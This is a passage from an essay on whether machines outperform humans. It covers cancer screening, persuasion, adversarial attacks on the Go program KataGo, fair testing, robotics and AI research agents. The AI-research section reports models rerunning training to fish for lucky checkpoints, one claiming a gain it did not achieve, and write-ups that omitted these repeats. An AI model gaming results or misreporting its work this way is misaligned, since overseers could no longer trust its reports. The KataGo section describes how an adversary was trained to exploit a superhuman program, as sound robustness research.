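
Most of the improvement in these percentages comes from the extra cancers screening found. The number it missed fell only from 93 to 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had stayed at 93, the detection rate with AI would still have been 338/431, or 78%. Finding a cancer early often helps, but some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm.

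At least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a more direct comparison, in which researchers ran a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, while the first radiologist to read each mammogram had detected 43.7%. Both figures are lower than the Swedish ones, probably because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. But the system would have raised about 57 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 48 for the radiologists. When the researchers tried the system on new cases at 12 sites, they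 had to adjust its threshold for suspicion because the images differed from the old ones.

### Persuading strangers

Persuasion has no right answer, but we can measure whether someone's opinion changes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

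The AI systems, which the researchers told to persuade by giving information, did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Points of opinion change | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

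For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so making more claims may help even when some are false.

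The machine was better than the coached debaters at changing a stranger's mind in a quarter of an hour of typing, but only as good as them when both sides were limited to the same number of words at a fixed speed. One could argue that the limited contest was the fair one because both sides had the same number of words, though writing quickly is part of being good at typed conversation.

The AI also raised more money in another experiment, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21. The canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voices and facial expressions as they can on a doorstep.

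Much of the effect on opinions was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### The objection that the task never needed intelligence

When a machine wins at a task, people often reply that the task didn't require intelligence after all. According to HackerNoon, the researchers who were disappointed by computer chess had wanted machines to win by general intelligence rather than brute force.

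The reply is partly right. Before 1997 it was reasonable to expect that a machine able to beat Kasparov would have abilities useful outside chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, so chess turned out to be a poor test of those abilities, and it was honest to revise the test after learning this.

But redefining intelligence to exclude a task doesn't change who won at it. If we excluded every task as soon as a machine mastered it, the claim that machines lack intelligence would be true by definition, whatever machines could do.

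The reply also raises a question about people, because if chess requires no intelligence, Kasparov's games are not evidence that he is intelligent. One can answer, following Block, that intelligence depends on the processing, so Kasparov might use intelligence to find a move that Deep Blue finds by calculation. That position is consistent, but it concedes that Deep Blue finds the move too.

People can avoid shifting the standard by naming a test in advance. Understanding AI reports that in March 2026 Tao explained that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Eight months later, a machine had done much of the work of solving it. The proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say how much new mathematics it contains. If mathematicians find a great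 deal, it will be hard to call the problem mechanical. Finding little would mean they had misjudged what the problem required, but they made that judgment before any machine had solved it.

### What happens to the missing premise

The weaker form of Premise 3, that other means do a task worse than the human ones, is false for chess, Go and typed persuasion, where machines have outperformed leading human experts by the same standard. It is also false for proving theorems, if the standard is a correct proof, since people had tried and failed to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The addition example refutes only the stronger form, that nothing else can do the task at all. The Swedish trial tests neither form, because both groups relied on radiologists. The British comparison is evidence against the weaker form for detecting cancers, but less clearly for screening as a whole, where false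 alarms also matter.

These results don't affect capacities defined by their process. If playing chess meant seeing the board in chunks, then Deep Blue never played it.

They also don't prove that Premise 3 is false for every other task, since some task may need something that only brains have. But a critic who says so can't just point out that the machine has no neurons, because Deep Blue had none either and still beat the world chess champion.

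## Whether winning at tasks shows general superiority

A machine that beats a champion might still lose to another opponent, under other conditions or at another task. Some such losses reveal something about how the machine works, but many have had more ordinary causes. People who doubt machines often expect these losses to show that the mechanism was inadequate all along.

### Tricking a superhuman Go program

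KataGo is a freely available Go program that learns by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and it plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's weights. It began with random moves and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so it played early, weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

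The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It lured KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million steps of search per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

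The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor player that loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would practically never lose. Other players have since beaten several other strong programs the same way.

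KataGo's developers made the ring trick harder to use but did not eliminate it. In December 2022 they began starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary won 65% of its games against a later KataGo. After the developers added more positions to the training, another adversary won 56% of its games against that version, even though KataGo was searching 16 times as long.

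This doesn't mean that people are better at Go than KataGo. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses in the three years before their program found them. But "superhuman" describes how KataGo performs against opponents who are trying to play good Go, and KataGo may do much worse against one who is looking for its weaknesses. The difference would matter a great deal if a similar program were trading shares against hostile rivals, though it hardly matters to someone who wants a practice partner.

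The contest was also unequal because the adversary could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo as many times as needed. Nobody can do that with Lee Sedol, who might have blind spots too. But a champion who lost a ring of stones once would look out for rings in the next game, while KataGo stays vulnerable to the same trick until somebody retrains it.

### What makes a comparison fair

Psychologists have long had to compare minds that face different obstacles. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, suggests borrowing their distinction between performance and competence, or underlying knowledge. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They probably drop their toys because they are clumsy, not because they know nothing about gravity.

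Other failures persist when the test is made fairer. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack our capacity for language.

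Firestone recommends similar care with machines. One method is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph of a cat that are invisible to us can make an image classifier label it a dog. When researchers passed the images through a model of the human retina first, they had to make larger changes to cause the error, and people who glimpsed the altered pictures also called them dogs.

When comparing people with machines, it can also help to give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the labels on that list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance.

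Firestone asks whether machines resemble us, but we need the same care when we ask which of us does better. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts AI models in unfamiliar environments where they have to work out the goal without instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning.

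The official set-up is useful because it tests every company's model in the same way and without outside aids. But a person solving one of these puzzles can remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and nobody would call that an outside aid. The higher score is more informative about whether the model can solve the puzzles at all.

The time limit can also decide who wins. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. The agents did better when everyone had two hours, but the humans gained more from extra time and overtook them. The agents used models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of who would win today, but testing with a single time limit could still be misleading.

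The canvassers had to type, which put them at a disadvantage against the AI persuaders. Machines may also have seen a test's answers during training. A fair test therefore sometimes has to remove a machine's advantages or an obstacle that has nothing to do with the task.

Human performance needs to be measured just as carefully, so Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) propose standards for doing this in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. For example, someone who says that language models fall short of us because they misremember facts is comparing them with an idealized person who never does.

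### Running is easier than housework

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers fairly easily, but that nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, which gave natural selection time to refine those skills, while abstract reasoning is far more recent. We find reasoning hard because we are not very good at it, and we find picking up a cup easy because our brains do the work without our noticing.

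The explanation is plausible, but how long ago a skill evolved is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a machine. Running is much older than chess, yet robots have now beaten the best human times at several distances. The networks that control a robot's legs can be quite small, with under 10 million adjustable numbers according to Frey and colleagues, compared with billions in a language model. Engineers usually train them in simulation, where a robot can practise for thousands of hours without breaking anything. They also vary the simulated conditions at random, so that the controller can cope when the real robot or ground is slightly different.

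Housework is harder to practise in simulation. A simulator can model stiff legs on a firm track fairly well, but a shirt can crumple in countless ways, and a robot folding it needs to sense how firmly it is holding the cloth. Frey and colleagues report that artificial skin could give robots a better sense of touch, but that it wears out too soon and is difficult to build into a robot. Robots also have less data to learn from. Language models could learn from the text on the internet, but nobody has recorded what millions of hands feel while washing up.

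In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, with remote operators to help with chores it had not learned. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried one, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, even though a person was controlling it. The slowness must therefore have come from the robot's body or the remote connection. Robots have improved since then, but roboticists still consider laundry harder for them than sprinting, and people seem to be much better at doing all the chores in an unfamiliar home.

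This gap has something to do with mechanism, since human skin senses pressure almost everywhere and repairs itself. But a robot needs a durable sense of touch, and there is no obvious reason why that would require living skin.

### Can AI do AI research?

Research is a good test of breadth because it involves choosing an idea, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can do all of this without help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, and no internet access, to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method designed by humans that neither model had seen, in which an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

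Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and part of the gain came from things the task did not allow. Without those, and with equal training time, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying methods it had access to. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A human would therefore have to check everything the models reported, which removes much of the benefit of using them.

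Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match the human paper's result, although they had probably seen the paper during training. Fable 5 failed to match it even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models evidently had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out.

The comparison is biased toward human researchers, however, because published methods are picked out after they succeed, and we rarely hear about the people who spent 3,000 hours of computing on an idea that failed. To find out whether the models did worse than a typical researcher, Epoch AI would have to give several researchers the same task and resources, and preferably repeat the test with other methods.

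AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In the two case studies it reports, agents instead tackled the main question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results.

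AI agents do better at shorter research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents also succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks.

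OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Suppose researchers gave agents 100 tasks in March and the agents completed 23. If the researchers then stopped delegating 50 of the tasks that agents fail at, the success rate would rise to

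23/50 = 46%

without any improvement in the agents. But researchers may also have begun to delegate harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, in which case the real improvement was larger than the figures suggest.

Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An assistant can be more useful than a human colleague even if it can't do the whole job. Researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all its main ideas. Some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent.

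Ordinary office work is another test of breadth. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's index of test results.

### Whether AI already has general intelligence

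Some researchers think that such shortcomings no longer matter to whether AI is generally intelligent. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They define general intelligence as having "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. Salvaggio (2026) quotes this passage to dispute it in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*.

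ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* summarises four things that Chen and colleagues say general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection, since we don't expect every physicist to be as good as Einstein.
- Every ability, since we can't move eight arms independently like an octopus.
- A human way of working, since different mechanisms can carry out the same function.
- Superhuman ability, since no person outdoes the best experts in every field.

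They also reject the objection that AI has no body, because we would consider bodiless aliens intelligent if they talked to us by radio. As evidence, they cite gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad and an experiment in which 73% of people mistook the language model GPT-4.5 for a human.

Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that AI surpasses us. On their account, children, ordinary adults and geniuses all have general intelligence, at different levels. Their list of fields also leaves out physical skills, so a system could meet their definition without being able to load a dishwasher.

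Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that scores on separate tests don't add up to general intelligence, which has traditionally meant flexible and reliable performance in a wide range of situations. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could do it with photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people.

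A useful example is a comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still tended to answer confidently.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as evidence of a hidden difference in process. However, the difference also showed up in the models' answers, which were too confident, so a test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would have detected it. If a difference in mechanism makes a machine less reliable, we should be able to find situations in which the machine performs worse.

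Salvaggio objects that engineers design language models to produce the signs of intelligence, so judging the models by those signs is circular. The objection is fair for tests of whether a machine sounds human, but it has less force for mathematical proofs, because designing a model to produce proofs that look correct does not make them correct.

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms and argues that we lack adequate ways to measure what it can do. Mitchell suggests adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, and draws a lesson from a horse that seemed to do mathematics in the early 1900s.

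Clever Hans was a horse who answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners and stopped tapping when they unconsciously relaxed. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Asking how Hans did it helped Pfungst identify the test Hans would fail. If Hans had kept answering correctly even when his questioners didn't know the answers, it would have been much harder to deny that he could add.

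Others doubt that even humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun and the other researchers who proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence" think that evolution made us specialists who can't see our own blind spots. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* quotes their remark that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. It also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered a similar argument by saying that it confuses general with universal intelligence, and that brains are extremely general.

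Much of this dispute is about how broadly machines must succeed to count as generally superior. Chen and Marcus could agree on every test score and still disagree about that. Both would also have to accept that people are still better at some things and machines at others.

### Which gaps come from the mechanism

People can easily blame a machine's mechanism for an error that comes from its training. Most people shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin call it a cat, but many image classifiers called it an elephant. Some researchers saw this as a crucial difference between artificial and biological vision. Others then trained the same kind of network on pictures whose textures gave no clue to what they showed, and Firestone reports that it learned to go by shape. The network had always been able to use shape, but its earlier training had not required it to.

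Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them did little or no better than guessing, though they could easily learn to judge whether two shapes were touching. Firestone thought this failure probably reflected a deep difference between humans and machines, because none of the usual excuses applied. But other researchers later trained a deeper network of the same general type to judge sameness well.

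Both cases suggest checking whether a machine improves while its mechanism stays the same. If it does, the mechanism wasn't what held it back. OpenAI's March and October agents were both neural networks running on silicon chips, so the silicon wasn't what kept the March agents from doing tasks that the October agents could do.

The weakness in KataGo is a better candidate for a lasting gap, since it survived several rounds of repairs and turned up in other Go programs. But those programs also learned mainly from games against themselves. Such games probably contain few large rings, because neither side is trying to set that trap. If that is the cause, the fault lies in how the programs learn rather than in their being made of circuits, and a program that learned differently might not share it. KataGo also can't learn from a defeat during play, but only because its developers freeze the weights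 after training.
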